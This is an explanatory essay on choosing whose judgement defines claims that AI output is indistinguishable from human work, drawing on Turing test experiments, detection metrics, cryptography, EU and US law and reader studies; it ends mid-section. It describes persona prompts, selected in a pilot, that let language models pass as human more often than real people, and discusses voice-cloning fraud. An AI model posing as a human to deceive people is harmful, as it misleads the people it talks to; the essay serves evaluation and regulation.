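# Choosing the Reference Judge for Claims That AI Output Is Indistinguishable from Human Work

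## What a claim that AI output is "indistinguishable" leaves unsaid

People call AI output indistinguishable from human work when somebody tries to tell the two apart and fails. They say it of text, images, video, persuasive messages and computer code. Whether the claim is true depends on the output, the human work it is compared with and who is judging, but most claims name only the output. The *reference judge* is the person, panel or population whose ability to tell AI output from human work defines the claim. A claim can be true for one reference judge and false for another. Recent results from the Turing test, the best-known test of this kind, are a clear example.

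### One machine, two groups of judges

In the standard Turing test, a human interrogator exchanges typed messages with two "witnesses", a person and a machine. Both try to come across as the person, and the interrogator then says which is which. Jones and Bergen ran this test on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (2026), added a longer experiment.

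The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego, who earned course credit, and 158 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each played up to eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with the human and the AI on a split screen, wrote first in each conversation, and had five minutes before giving a verdict. The median round was only eight messages long.

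Jones and Bergen tested the machines with two prompts. The first gave some background facts and the goal of convincing the interrogator that the machine was human. The second added a persona, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. They chose this persona after a pilot that tried five prompts and seven models, and kept the combinations that performed best. They also delayed each reply in proportion to its length, to mimic reading and typing. To check that interrogators could catch a machine at all, they included two weaker opponents. One was GPT-4o, an older model, with the first prompt. The other was ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple text-matching rules.

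The win rate is the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. An interrogator who guesses at random gives the machine a win rate of about 50%.

| AI witness | Undergraduates, 5 minutes | Online participants, 5 minutes | Online participants, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | not run |
| GPT-5 with persona | not run | not run | 59% |
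| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMA-3.1, bare prompt | 26% | 47% | not run |
| GPT-4.5, bare prompt | 28% | 42% | not run |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, bare prompt | 17% | 25% | not run |

When LLaMA-3.1 was given the persona, undergraduates picked it over a real person as the human 45% of the time, and online participants did so 65% of the time. The pooled figure of 56% describes neither group. The groups differed even more with the bare prompt, where online participants were close to guessing while undergraduates identified the person correctly about three times in four.

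Jones and Bergen suggest that the undergraduates gained from common ground, since they could ask about the latest slang or lunch spots on campus. They also asked more logic and maths questions, while the online participants asked more about emotions. But the undergraduates compared the machine with fellow students, whose average age was about 21, and the online participants compared it with one another, with an average age of 39. A slangy young persona may be more convincing when compared with one group than with the other. The prompts also differed slightly, so it is unclear how much of the twenty-point gap is due to the interrogators.

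The 2026 version addresses the short five-minute limit with a 15-minute replication, which had 205 new Prolific participants and 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation and no option to stop early. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. Both persona-prompted models still won more than half their games, and interrogators identified ELIZA more often than before. The replication included no undergraduates, so it is unclear whether that sharper group would have made better use of the extra ten minutes.

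### What Turing asked for

The test goes back to *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950), which begins with a parlour game played without a machine. An interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman who are out of sight, and must work out which is the woman. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, while the woman tries to help. Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" as before.

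That question is the criterion, and it contains a comparison that most later versions drop. The machine has to cause as many mistakes as a man pretending to be a woman does. If men are bad at the pretence, the bar is low. The philosopher Jack Copeland, who introduced Turing's essay for a 2004 collection, insists that the man-woman game is part of how the test is scored. Jones and Bergen used 50% as their bar instead, which is also reasonable.

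The numbers people usually quote come from a later passage, where Turing predicts that in about fifty years computers will play the game so well that an "average interrogator" will identify them correctly at most 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning. Turing calls this a belief, but many readers have treated it as the pass mark. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists it among several rival ways to score the game, along with beating chance and the man-woman comparison.

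An interrogator who is right 70% of the time gives the machine a 30% win rate. If 30% is the threshold, GPT-4.5 and LLaMA with the bare prompt pass with the online participants and fail with the undergraduates. ELIZA, a program about sixty years old, wins 27.4% of its games against the online participants, so the threshold is low, at least with those judges.

Turing also does not say which population the "average interrogator" represents. Jones and Bergen note that the essay leaves open whether interrogators should be laypeople or experts, and how to motivate them. In a 1952 radio discussion, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, Turing replaced the lone interrogator with a jury that judges many times, and the machine passes if it fools a "considerable proportion" of the jurors. He again leaves the reader to decide whom the jury should represent.

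### The parts of a complete claim

A checkable claim has the form "this output is indistinguishable from this human work, for these judges, under these conditions, within this margin." The *comparison work* is the human work in that claim. The *judging conditions* are what the judges are told, how long they have, what they can compare, what they are paid, and which tools they may use. The *equivalence margin* is the largest departure from chance that the claimant will call "no difference", and the claimant fixes it before the test.

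Stated in full, the claim for one cell of the table is that psychology undergraduates at one Californian university judged LLaMA-3.1, given a particular persona prompt, to be the human in 45% of games against a fellow undergraduate. The chats were typed and lasted up to five minutes, and the judges knew that one of their two partners was a machine and earned course credit for playing. Each of these conditions could have been different, and in the table, changing several of them at once moves the result by twenty points.

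The output came from LLaMA with a prompt that had already won a pilot, so the result shows what the model can do at its best with help. The same model did far worse with the bare prompt. The claim also gives no margin for how far below 50% a win rate could fall and still count as indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen tested whether win rates fell significantly below 50%, and failing to find a shortfall is weaker evidence than showing that any shortfall is small.

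"Passes the Turing test" can refer to quite different claims. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) claims in its subtitle that a language model passes the test in Finland. Its experiment was completed in Finnish by 36 people from Tampere University's participant database. Each was judge and respondent at the same time, and four 50-euro gift cards were raffled off. A test outside English and the United States is useful, but its claim differs from the Californian one because the judges, rivals, language and stakes were different. Counting the two results simply as two passes of the Turing test loses most of the information in both.

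### Hit rate, false alarm rate and advantage

Comparing judges requires a measure of how well they tell AI from human work, and the obvious measures are misleading. For example, if nine in ten items are human work, a judge who answers "human" every time is right 90% of the time without detecting any AI work.

Two numbers fix this. The *hit rate* is the share of AI items that the judge correctly calls AI. The *false alarm rate* is the share of human items that the judge wrongly calls AI. The judge who always says "human" has a hit rate of zero and a false alarm rate of zero. A suspicious judge who always says "AI" scores 100% on both. In each case the difference is nil, and that difference is the *advantage*:

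advantage = hit rate − false alarm rate

An advantage of zero means that the judge's answers carry no information about the author. An advantage of one means that the judge is always right. It converts easily into balanced accuracy, the average of the judge's accuracy on AI items and on human items. Accuracy on AI items is the hit rate, accuracy on human items is one minus the false alarm rate, and so

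balanced accuracy = (hit rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2 = (1 + advantage) / 2.

An earlier study by Jones and Bergen shows why both rates are necessary. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) describes the study, in which each interrogator talked to one witness at a time. With its best prompt, GPT-4 persuaded interrogators that it was human in 49.7% of games, while real humans were judged human only 66% of the time. The hit rate was therefore 50.3%, the false alarm rate 34%, the advantage about 16 points, and the balanced accuracy about 58%. Interrogators did somewhat better than chance, but the 49.7% figure alone hides this because it doesn't include their judgments of real humans.

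That earlier study used *single-item judgement*: the judge sees one item and says whether a human or an AI made it. In the three-party test the judge sees an AI item and a human item together and must say which is which, a *forced choice*. There each verdict labels both witnesses at once, so a wrong verdict is a miss and a false alarm together, and the advantage is the share of right verdicts minus the share of wrong ones. For LLaMA with the persona it comes to about +9 points among the undergraduates and −29 points among the online participants. (One should not set these beside the 16 points above, since a judge with two witnesses to compare has the easier task.)

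A negative advantage means that the judges were wrong more often than right. If they are reliably wrong, their verdicts are still informative, because reversing them gives mostly correct answers. GPT-4.5 with the persona produced an advantage of −51 points among the online participants, so reversing all their verdicts would make 76% of them correct.

GPT-4.5 won three times in four, which raises the objection that it was distinguishable from the human witnesses. Jones and Bergen answer that real people also differ in how human they seem, so if two people competed as witnesses, one of them might win more often too. That is true of any two individuals, but a witness drawn at random from the online participants would win half the time, on average, against another drawn the same way. GPT-4.5 stood out by being too convincing. The result is better described as GPT-4.5 fooling its judges, which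 for many purposes, such as fraud, is the thing to worry about. A margin that extends both above and below chance distinguishes this result from a finding of "no difference".

### Indistinguishable to a class of judges

Cryptographers have had a precise definition of indistinguishability since they began to define secure encryption mathematically, and that definition has always included the judge. In the survey *Mathematical Foundations of Modern Cryptography*, Goldwasser, who helped introduce the idea, describes a field in which success and failure exist only "relative to the observer".

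The definition starts with two sources, X and Y, each of which produces strings of symbols at random according to its own probabilities. A distinguisher is an algorithm A that reads one string and answers 1 or 0. One then asks how differently A behaves on the two sources:

| Pr[A(x) = 1] − Pr[A(y) = 1] |

Here x is a string from X and y is a string from Y. If X is the AI, Y is the human writers, and the answer 1 means "an AI made this", then the first probability is the hit rate, the second is the false alarm rate, and the whole expression is the absolute value of the advantage. Because of the vertical bars, a distinguisher who is reliably wrong also counts as successful.

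X and Y are computationally indistinguishable if, for every algorithm in a stated class, this gap shrinks towards zero faster than the inverse of any polynomial as the strings grow longer. The usual class is all algorithms that run in polynomial time, the standard formal meaning of "feasible". Goldwasser points out that one can choose another class, such as algorithms with limited memory. *Modulus Computational Entropy* (2013) gives a definition that applies to people almost unchanged. It calls two sets (F, ε)-indistinguishable if no function in the class F separates them with an advantage greater than ε. Replacing F with the reference judges and ε with the equivalence margin gives most of the general form of the claim.

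Goldwasser also remarks that the definition makes no sense for a single string, since either source could have produced it. The same holds for a single essay or photograph. One poem that fooled a critic is therefore not enough to support a claim about a system, which needs a sample of the system's output.

Under this definition, if no judge in a class F has an advantage above ε, then no judge in a smaller class G within F does either. The converse fails, because a judge in F but outside G might still have an advantage above ε. So a claim that holds for strong judges also covers weaker ones, but not the other way around.

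At the top of the order sits the class of every possible distinguisher. *Weak Zero-Knowledge and One-Way Functions* (2026) states the limit: the statistical distance between two sources, which is half the sum of the differences between the probabilities they give to each outcome, caps the advantage of any distinguisher, even one with unlimited computing power. If the distance is tiny, nobody will ever tell. Unfortunately no experiment can establish this for an AI system. Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents*, who carry the cryptographic definition over to conversation, observe that one would have to check the system's behaviour in infinitely many contexts. Their practical conclusion is that A must be indistinguishable from B "to something", and that the tester has to say what. (Their "advantage" is accuracy minus one half, so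 it is half the advantage defined here, and a margin of 0.05 in their paper corresponds to 0.10.)

There can be a wide gap between what a weak judge and an all-powerful one can detect. Cryptography depends on this gap, because if functions exist that are easy to compute and hard to reverse, then some sources differ greatly but no feasible algorithm can tell them apart. People can also miss differences that are present in a text. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) reports two series of experiments in which more than 3,800 people judged pairs of written answers to questions about short stories. The answers came from humans and GPT models. A simple statistical model that used features such as length, typing errors and punctuation separated GPT-5's answers from human ones with 92.5% balanced accuracy. The human judges beat chance only weakly. On d′, a sensitivity score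 on which zero means guessing, they scored 0.77 when asked to find the AI's answer and 0.27 when asked to find the human's. GPT-5 scored about 2 on both tasks.

Algorithms can be ordered exactly from weak to strong, because a class with more computing time contains the class with less. Human judges can't be ordered this way, because a judge who is stronger in one respect may be weaker in another. A literary critic, for example, may miss slang that would give a chatbot away to a teenager. Wellyanto and colleagues cite work on imitations of a particular person's private messages, which fail to fool the person's acquaintances but do far better against strangers. An untrained sister might well beat a professional linguist at this task, because she knows the person.

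Software judges have no consistent ranking either. In *Inverse Turing Bench*, Hager, Rathi and colleagues (2026) turned transcripts from the Jones and Bergen games into 557 pairs and asked automated judges to find the human conversation in each. GPTZero, a commercial detector of AI text, did best overall with 89.4%, against 77.9% for the language model Claude Opus 4.6, 75.9% for GPT-5.5 and 54.6% for human judges. But on the pairs that involved ELIZA, GPTZero scored 59%, while both language models were right every time. GPTZero looks for statistical traces of modern language models, and ELIZA is not one. With the persona prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 95.8% to 59%, while GPTZero held steady.

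The cryptographic definition covers every member of the class, whereas a study of people normally reports an average, and a panel can average 50% while one member is right nearly every time. Jones and Bergen suggest recruiting experts in AI or psychology to find out whether such people exist for their test. Among their own participants, neither knowledge of language models nor frequent use of chatbots, the obvious signs of a strong judge, consistently predicted accuracy. Evidence from a supposedly strong judge therefore applies to a weaker one only as far as there is reason to think that the weaker one has no knowledge or habit that the strong one lacks.

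### Detection, preference and effect

People who say that AI output is as good as human work may mean that judges cannot tell who made it, that judges like it as much, or that it does its job as well. These are claims about detection, preference and effect, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

The Turing test measures whether interrogators can detect the AI, so a winner need not be likeable. Some interrogators took ELIZA for a human because it was sarcastic, or because they did not think an AI would be so rude. It is hard to believe that they would also have voted it pleasant company. GPT-4.5's overall win rate of 73% means that it matched the interrogators' idea of a human better than the humans did, but the interrogators were not asked which partner they would rather talk to.

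Making an AI harder to detect can make it less useful. In the Jones and Bergen games, one of the reasons most associated with correct verdicts was that a witness lacked knowledge an AI should have had, so a system that shows everything it knows is easier to catch. Bergen, quoted in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, remarks that the traits that won are not the mathematical and logical problem-solving that Turing probably had in mind. Turing did anticipate the conflict, however. One of the sample questions in his 1950 essay asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the answer comes after a pause of about thirty seconds and is wrong by a hundred, which makes it an excellent imitation of a person but useless as arithmetic.

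Jones and Bergen say that such systems could undetectably replace parts of jobs that consist of short conversations. Their data support the claim that the systems would go undetected, at least for five or fifteen minutes and with judges like theirs, but the claim that they could replace workers also needs evidence of how well they do the work. A customer who cannot tell that a help-line agent is a machine may still get the wrong refund, which a study would detect only by checking the refunds.

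## Deciding whose judgement the claim is about

People make claims of indistinguishability for a purpose, such as warning the public or selling a service. That purpose determines whose mistakes would matter, and so who the reference judge should be. An evaluator should therefore ask who would have to be fooled for the harm or benefit at stake to occur, and then test those people or others as similar to them as possible. If evaluators instead recruit whoever is easy to reach, readers have to guess what the result is good for.

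### Four uses and their judges

Suppose a consumer agency wants to warn people that fraudsters can clone a relative's voice. The reference judge is the audience the calls reach, including people who have never heard of voice cloning. If the agency tests students who follow AI news, they will probably catch more fakes than that audience would, and the agency will understate the risk. If it tests only very credulous people, it will overstate the risk, and some listeners will hang up on relatives who really are in trouble.

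Even with the right audience, an average can mislead. A panel that detects 98% of fake calls looks nearly perfect, but at that rate a fraudster who makes 10,000 calls still fools 200 people. A warning needs to include the number of people fooled and some idea of who they are.

A university that relies on examiners to catch AI-written essays needs to know how well those examiners do it at their normal workload. Testing a rested specialist with one essay and plenty of time would make the university too confident in its marking. Testing online volunteers could lead it to abandon a check that works, since examiners know the course and sometimes the student. Both error rates matter, because a false alarm accuses an honest student. Suppose an examiner reads 200 essays, 20 of them by AI, with a hit rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 5%. The examiner flags 12 AI essays and 9 honest ones. More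 than two in five of the accusations are false, even though the advantage (hit rate minus false alarm rate) is 55 points.

When a company says that its AI can replace a lawyer or a translator, the judge is the client who would otherwise pay for the work, or a peer who knows the craft. The client is the better judge of qualities that clients can see. A peer is necessary when faults surface late, such as a missing clause that nobody notices until a dispute years later. If the company asks the general public, it will probably overclaim, because untrained readers can check little more than whether the document looks like a contract. Peers can err in the other direction and reject sound work for habits of phrasing that no client minds, since most clients care less about who wrote the contract than about whether it holds up.

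The claim that no one can tell is the most demanding, and its judge is the most able person or panel available. One person who is reliably right refutes it, even if the average judge does badly. A claimant who tests ordinary judges and then writes "no one" has shown at most that most people can't tell. Finding the ablest judge takes two rounds, because some people score well by luck. If 200 people guess on 20 items each, there is a better than even chance that at least one of them gets 16 or more right. The evaluator has to retest the top scorers on fresh items. Even then, the accurate wording is that nobody in a named group could tell, since the best judge in the world may not have been tested.

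A study can be good evidence for one of these uses and poor evidence for another. The online participants in Jones and Bergen's Turing tests are fair stand-ins for people who meet a stranger in a chat window, except that they knew one of their two partners was a machine. Their results are weak evidence that no one can tell the machine from the human, because the undergraduates did better.

### Standard persons in law

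Courts had to decide whose judgement counts long before chatbots existed, and they chose that of a hypothetical person. The best-known account of this person in EU law is the European Court of Justice's *Gut Springenheide GmbH and Rudolf Tusky v Oberkreisdirektor des Kreises Steinfurt* (1998). A German company sold its eggs as "six-grain", although the six cereals made up only 60% of the hens' feed. A German appeal court held that the label was likely to mislead a significant proportion of consumers, and the company objected that the court had no expert opinion to prove it.

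Germany's Federal Administrative Court then asked the European court whether the law meant real consumers, whose expectations a survey might have to establish, or an "objectified" consumer, whom judges could reason about without a survey. The European court answered that national judges must consider what a label would lead "an average consumer who is reasonably well-informed and reasonably observant and circumspect" to expect. Judges should generally do this themselves, but if they find a case particularly difficult, they may use a consumer poll or an expert's report as guidance. The court left national courts to decide what percentage of misled consumers would justify a ban.

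The European Union's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) put the average consumer into legislation. Under its recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, if a practice targets a particular group, such as children, the benchmark is the average member of that group. The same applies if a practice is likely to distort only the behaviour of people who are susceptible because of age, infirmity or credulity, provided that the trader could reasonably foresee it. The recitals also state that "The average consumer test is not a statistical test", which is a warning against trying to settle the matter with a survey. Schebesta and Purnhagen, in *Island or Ocean*, looked for every EU law that explicitly uses the term "average consumer" and found that only this directive had produced significant case law.

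The EU AI Act uses the same reference person. Under Article 50(1), providers of AI systems that interact directly with people must design them so that those people learn that they are dealing with an AI. This duty does not apply if that is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person, given the circumstances and context of use. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) tie this wording to the average consumer and set out a two-step method. The provider first identifies the audience the system will reach, including people outside the target group who could foreseeably come across it. It then assesses how well-informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is.

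The Commission reads the exemption narrowly, applying it only where there is "almost no doubt left" for the average member of the audience. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use qualifies, but a help-desk chatbot whose replies customers may take for a person's does not. The Commission adds that people who know chatbots exist may not recognise one in conversation. Providers also cannot use the exemption for a system open to the general public if that public includes vulnerable people to whom it is less obvious that they are dealing with AI.

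The standards for "obvious" and "indistinguishable" are therefore far apart. A chatbot that four in five users recognise as AI meets neither, and a provider does not qualify for the exemption just by showing that its users beat chance.

Article 50(4) uses a different judge. Professional users of AI must disclose deep fakes, which the Act defines as AI-made or AI-altered images, audio or video that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful. To apply this definition, the European Commission considers the whole range of people likely to see the material, rather than the average person. If children or elderly people are foreseeably among them, deceiving that part of the audience may be enough to make something a deep fake. Only foreseeable viewers count, so a company that puts a clip in its internal newsletter need not plan for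 the whole internet. Lawyers noted this departure from consumer law while the guidelines were still a draft, for example in Greenberg Traurig's *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*. Both choices favour protection, because an exemption judged by a less alert person is harder to get and a labelling duty judged by the most easily deceived viewers covers more material.

These duties have applied since 2 August 2026. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act. Systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply with Article 50(2), which requires machine-readable marks on AI output and so needs no human judge. Paul, Weiss' *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content* gives 2 February 2027 as the date for one remaining part, the interoperability of watermark detection.

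The US Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) defines a digital forgery as an intimate image of an identifiable individual, made or altered by technological means, that a "reasonable person" looking at the whole picture would find "indistinguishable" from a genuine one. Publishing a forgery of an adult without consent is a crime if it causes or is meant to cause harm, with some further conditions. The definition does not specify how long the reasonable person looks, whether they suspect a forgery or whether they may zoom in.

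The choice of judge matters here because the victim usually knows that she never posed for the picture, and people close to her may know it too. If the law had required that no one could tell the picture was fake, it would have protected hardly anyone. The damage comes from what colleagues, strangers and employers believe, and a reasonable person is a sensible stand-in for them.

An older provision of the U.S. Code, on sexual images of minors, comes closer to describing a test. It defines "indistinguishable" as "virtually indistinguishable", meaning that an ordinary person viewing the image would conclude that it showed an actual minor. The definition excludes drawings, cartoons, sculptures and paintings.

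The criminal part of the 2025 Act took effect when the president signed it on 19 May 2025, according to the law firm McNees. Since 19 May 2026, online platforms have had to offer a way to request removal and to take images down within 48 hours of a valid request. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, enforces these duties. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that the first man convicted under the Act received 15 years in September 2026, for crimes that also included cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child sexual abuse. He pleaded guilty to publishing digital forgeries, so no jury decided what a reasonable person would have seen.

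### What to do with a person nobody can recruit

An evaluator cannot recruit the reasonable person for a panel, because the reasonable person is partly a standard of care. It sets how much attention the law expects of people, and real people may be more or less attentive. But evidence about real people still helps. The European court allowed polls as guidance in difficult cases, and a court's sense of what ordinary people notice can become outdated as AI systems improve. The Commission observes that people find it increasingly hard to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

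The best approach is to treat the legal person as a specification for the sample and the judging conditions. The evaluator identifies the audience, samples from it, and turns the adjectives into checkable criteria. "Well-informed" might mean that participants know that software can imitate a voice. "Observant" might mean that they pass an attention check unrelated to the task. "Circumspect" is harder to define, and any criterion for it will be open to dispute. The criteria must not depend on the verdicts. An evaluator who drops everybody who missed the AI, on the ground that a reasonable person would have noticed, has fixed the result in advance. Reporting results with and without the screening also helps readers see how much of the finding comes from the sample and how much from the standard.

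Another option is to test two groups on either side of the standard, one more careful than the law expects and one less. If even the careful group mistakes a forged picture for a real photograph, a reasonable person presumably would too. If even the careless group sees at once that a help-desk agent is a machine, it is hard to deny that this is obvious. When the groups disagree, a court has to settle the legal question. Since people cannot be ranked simply from weak to strong, the two groups should differ in attention and information and otherwise be as alike as possible.

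For the harm that Congress had in mind, the share of viewers who believe the forgery is a better measure than the advantage. Both American definitions depend on whether a viewer would take the picture for real, which concerns only missed forgeries, while the advantage also depends on false alarms. Suppose a panel believes 90% of forgeries and 99% of genuine photographs. Its hit rate is 10% and its false alarm rate is 1%, so its advantage is 9 points. With a large enough sample, the forgeries are statistically distinguishable, even though they fool the panel nine times in ten. A very suspicious panel that calls half of the forgeries and half of the genuine photographs fake has an advantage of zero, yet half of its members do not believe the forgery.

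For the "obvious" exemption, the share of users who recognise the AI is not quite enough. If 88% of a chatbot's customers say they are talking to an AI, they may all be certain, or they may be making a good guess. The evaluator should also ask how sure they are, because "almost no doubt left" describes a state of mind. The other 12% matter too, since among 100,000 customers they are 12,000 people. The Commission gives no percentage at which doubt has almost gone, so the evaluator should choose a threshold before the test, explain the choice and report something like "88% of 1,000 customers recognised the AI, and 70% were certain". A regulator or court can then decide whether that result makes the AI obvious.

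### Choosing the human work

A claim about a given judge still depends on what that judge compares. When the judge sees one item at a time, the human items determine the false alarm rate and the AI items determine the hit rate, as long as the judge's standards stay the same. A claimant can therefore lower the judge's advantage without changing the AI, by choosing human work that judges tend to mistake for AI output.

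Weak human work makes AI output look better when judges are asked which work they prefer, because an amateur story is easier to beat than a professional one. But it can also make AI output easier to detect. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, typing errors helped a simple statistical model separate GPT-5's answers from human ones, and hurried amateurs make more of these errors. Careful writers remove them, so their work may be harder to tell from AI output even though it is better. With human judges, professional work raises the false alarm rate if they take polish as a sign of AI, and lowers it if they take polish as a sign of human skill.

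How the human work was selected also matters. If a test compares AI poems with those in a famous anthology, the human poems have been through many rounds of selection, and a judge may recognise one. A random sample of poems from a writing class is a much lower standard. Either comparison can be fair, but only the second supports a claim about what people ordinarily write, and only for people in writing classes.

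The evaluator also needs to know that the human work is human. Suppose a share c of the supposedly human items came from an AI of the same kind. Judges will call those items AI at the hit rate, so the measured false alarm rate becomes

measured false alarm rate = (1 − c) × false alarm rate + c × hit rate,

and subtracting this from the hit rate gives

measured advantage = (1 − c) × true advantage.

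If a fifth of the student essays in the human pile are actually AI-written, a judge's advantage of 50 points shrinks to 40. The evaluator can avoid this by using work that predates the technology, although old work may differ in subject and style. Another option is to have people write under supervision, which may make them hurry.

### Choosing the AI output

A first attempt and the best of many attempts support different claims. Suppose each output has a chance p of passing for human work, and a person who generates n of them can spot one that passes. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one passes is

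1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 20% chance of convincing the judge, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts will do so is about 89%, even though the system has not improved. A user who picks one of the ten to submit will succeed at most that often, because they may misjudge what will convince someone else. Choosing a prompt works in a similar way. LLaMA-3.1, for example, did much better with the persona that Jones and Bergen chose after a pilot.

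When a person picks the output, the claim covers the system and that person together. This is the right claim for fraud, because fraudsters also pick. For a claim about replacing professionals, picking is labour that somebody has to pay for. If choosing the best of ten translations takes a trained translator, the AI has not replaced the translator. The AI and human work should also be selected in the same way unless the intended use justifies a difference. Comparing the best of fifty AI images with one random photograph per photographer mostly measures the value of having fifty attempts.

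| Use of the claim | Human work to compare | AI output to test |
|---|---|---|
| Warning about impersonation | Genuine calls, messages or pictures of the kind that the audience receives | The best that a motivated fraudster could produce and select |
| Relying on a gatekeeper | A random sample of honest submissions, written to the same deadline | What a cheat would hand in, including light editing |
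| Replacing a professional | What the client would otherwise get for the same money and time | First attempts, or selected ones with the cost of selection counted |
| "No one can tell" | A random sample of competent work in the same genre, of known authorship | A random sample of everything the system produces for the task |

The last row calls for randomly selected output because the claim is about the system. If the claimant has removed the outputs that were recognisably AI-made, the test can show only that some of the system's work goes undetected, which is true of many systems whose work people usually recognise.

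## Choosing readers to judge text

The dpa news agency report *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) covers a study of fiction. Its judge is "people", meaning the 1,682 readers who took part in the experiment. A novelist, a professional editor of AI drafts or an old friend of the supposed author might have done better, since each knows something that most readers don't.

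Readers can know how AI systems tend to write, how good work in a genre is made, or how one particular person writes, and they can know any of these without the others. A *general judge*, such as a typical participant in an online survey, has no special skill in the craft or with AI. An *AI-familiar judge* often uses AI to produce the kind of output in question. A *field expert*, such as a novelist or a surgeon who reviews papers, has training in the craft that the AI imitates. Friends and relatives of the author may have no relevant training and still be the hardest people to fool, because they know how the author writes.

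### General readers

The study behind dpa's headline, led by Deena Weisberg of Villanova University, appeared in the journal *Judgment and Decision Making*. It used three stories by human authors and three that an AI generated from them, according to the Beijing newspaper 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026). Mehrotra (2026) reports in *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher* that readers struggled to tell which were which and often rated the AI versions higher, at least until they learned who had written them.

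The experiment had many readers but only three human stories and three AI stories, so one dull human story would drag down the human average however many people read it. The AI also worked from the human stories, so the experiment can't show how readers would respond to a story that an AI had invented by itself.

The fantasy author Mark Lawrence ran a similar test on a blog, with four AI stories and four by well-known authors, each about 350 words long. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reports that the 964 voters could not reliably tell the two kinds apart and preferred the AI stories. The voters chose to take part and presumably read more fantasy than most adults, so at best they represent keen fantasy readers.

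*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgements from 1,054 participants on news articles by people and by six language models, and found no reliable ability to tell them apart. Participants made only about two judgements each on average, so the study could not distinguish someone who always spots AI text from someone who guessed right twice, and could only describe average ability. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a paper about Amazon reviews, cites similar earlier results, with accuracy of 50–52% on AI-written self-presentations across six experiments with 4,600 participants, and 46.6% on poems.

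General judges sometimes beat chance. In *A moral Turing test* (2026), a series of experiments from Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices and said whether a person or a language model had written each one. They consistently did better than chance, but their accuracy stayed below 75%.

Ramos (2026), in *Is it Cake or is it AI?*, reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 in which people tried to tell AI text, images or voices from human ones. In 17 of them the researchers concluded that people had no reliable skill, in six they concluded that people did, and in seven they took no clear position. Accuracy ran from 28% to 100%. Ramos's summary is that people "on average and in general" do not reliably beat chance. (The search covered one database, Scopus, and Ramos screened the first 1,200 of 22,541 records, so there may be relevant studies missing.)

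The text studies look less uniform when one lists some of them by judge:

| Judges | Text | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 576 Hungarian-speaking adults | Stories | 66% right |
| 60 trainee teachers | School essays | 49.9% right |
| 63 university lecturers | Excerpts in the style of German theses | Right on 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones |
| 17 medical school admissions readers | Personal statements | 56% right |
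| 2 raters of physiotherapy applicants | Personal statements | 97% and 99% right |
| 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons | Full research manuscripts | 54% right |
| 20 university English instructors | Translations into Arabic | Recognised 28% of machine translations |
| 2 expert poets | Poetry | Both identified the AI's poem |

The two physiotherapy raters were almost never wrong and agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that both had noticed the same giveaway. The poets' results are weaker evidence, because if each poet was choosing between two poems, two people guessing would both be right one time in four.

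Neither pair could have counted as better than chance in Ramos's statistical comparison. Ramos put a 95% confidence interval around each accuracy figure and used the number of judges, not the number of judgements, as the sample size. When n judges all score perfectly, the lower end of that interval (a Wilson interval) is

n / (n + 3.84).

For two judges this is 34%, and at least four are needed to exceed 50%. The caution makes sense for predicting how other admissions raters would do, because two people are a poor sample of a profession. But two people who label a whole set of statements almost without error are enough to refute a claim that no one can tell AI statements from human ones, at least for those statements.

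The counts of 17 and six are also less informative because Ramos sorted studies by their stated conclusions, and researchers use different standards for skill. Ramos counts six runners and coaches who judged training plans with 67% accuracy as having no reliable skill, but counts 250 people who scored 61% on pictures of faces as having skill. The lecturers in the table are also in the group with no reliable skill, though their hit rate of 57% was 21 points above their false alarm rate of 36%. That advantage is far too small to justify accusing a student.

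The 28% at the bottom of the range is a hit rate, the share of AI-written texts that the instructors correctly identified. Without their false alarm rate, we can't tell whether they were worse than chance at distinguishing AI text from human text or just reluctant to label text as AI-written.

Ramos's table describes the judges by occupation, age or language but doesn't record how often they write with AI. If that experience makes a small group of readers very good at recognizing AI text, the review would not show it.

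### Readers who write with AI

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, looked for such a group. They hired freelancers through Upwork to read 300 English non-fiction articles of under 1,000 words, in five batches of 60. Half of each batch came from eight American publications, including the New York Times and Scientific American. For each of these articles, a language model wrote a counterpart from the title, subtitle, approximate length and publication name. The readers saw the articles in random order and without titles so that they could not match the pairs.

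For each article, the readers gave a verdict and a confidence rating from 1 to 5, marked the passages they had used as clues, and explained their decision in a paragraph. They earned $2 per article, or about $15 to $30 an hour. Nobody told them which articles they had got wrong.

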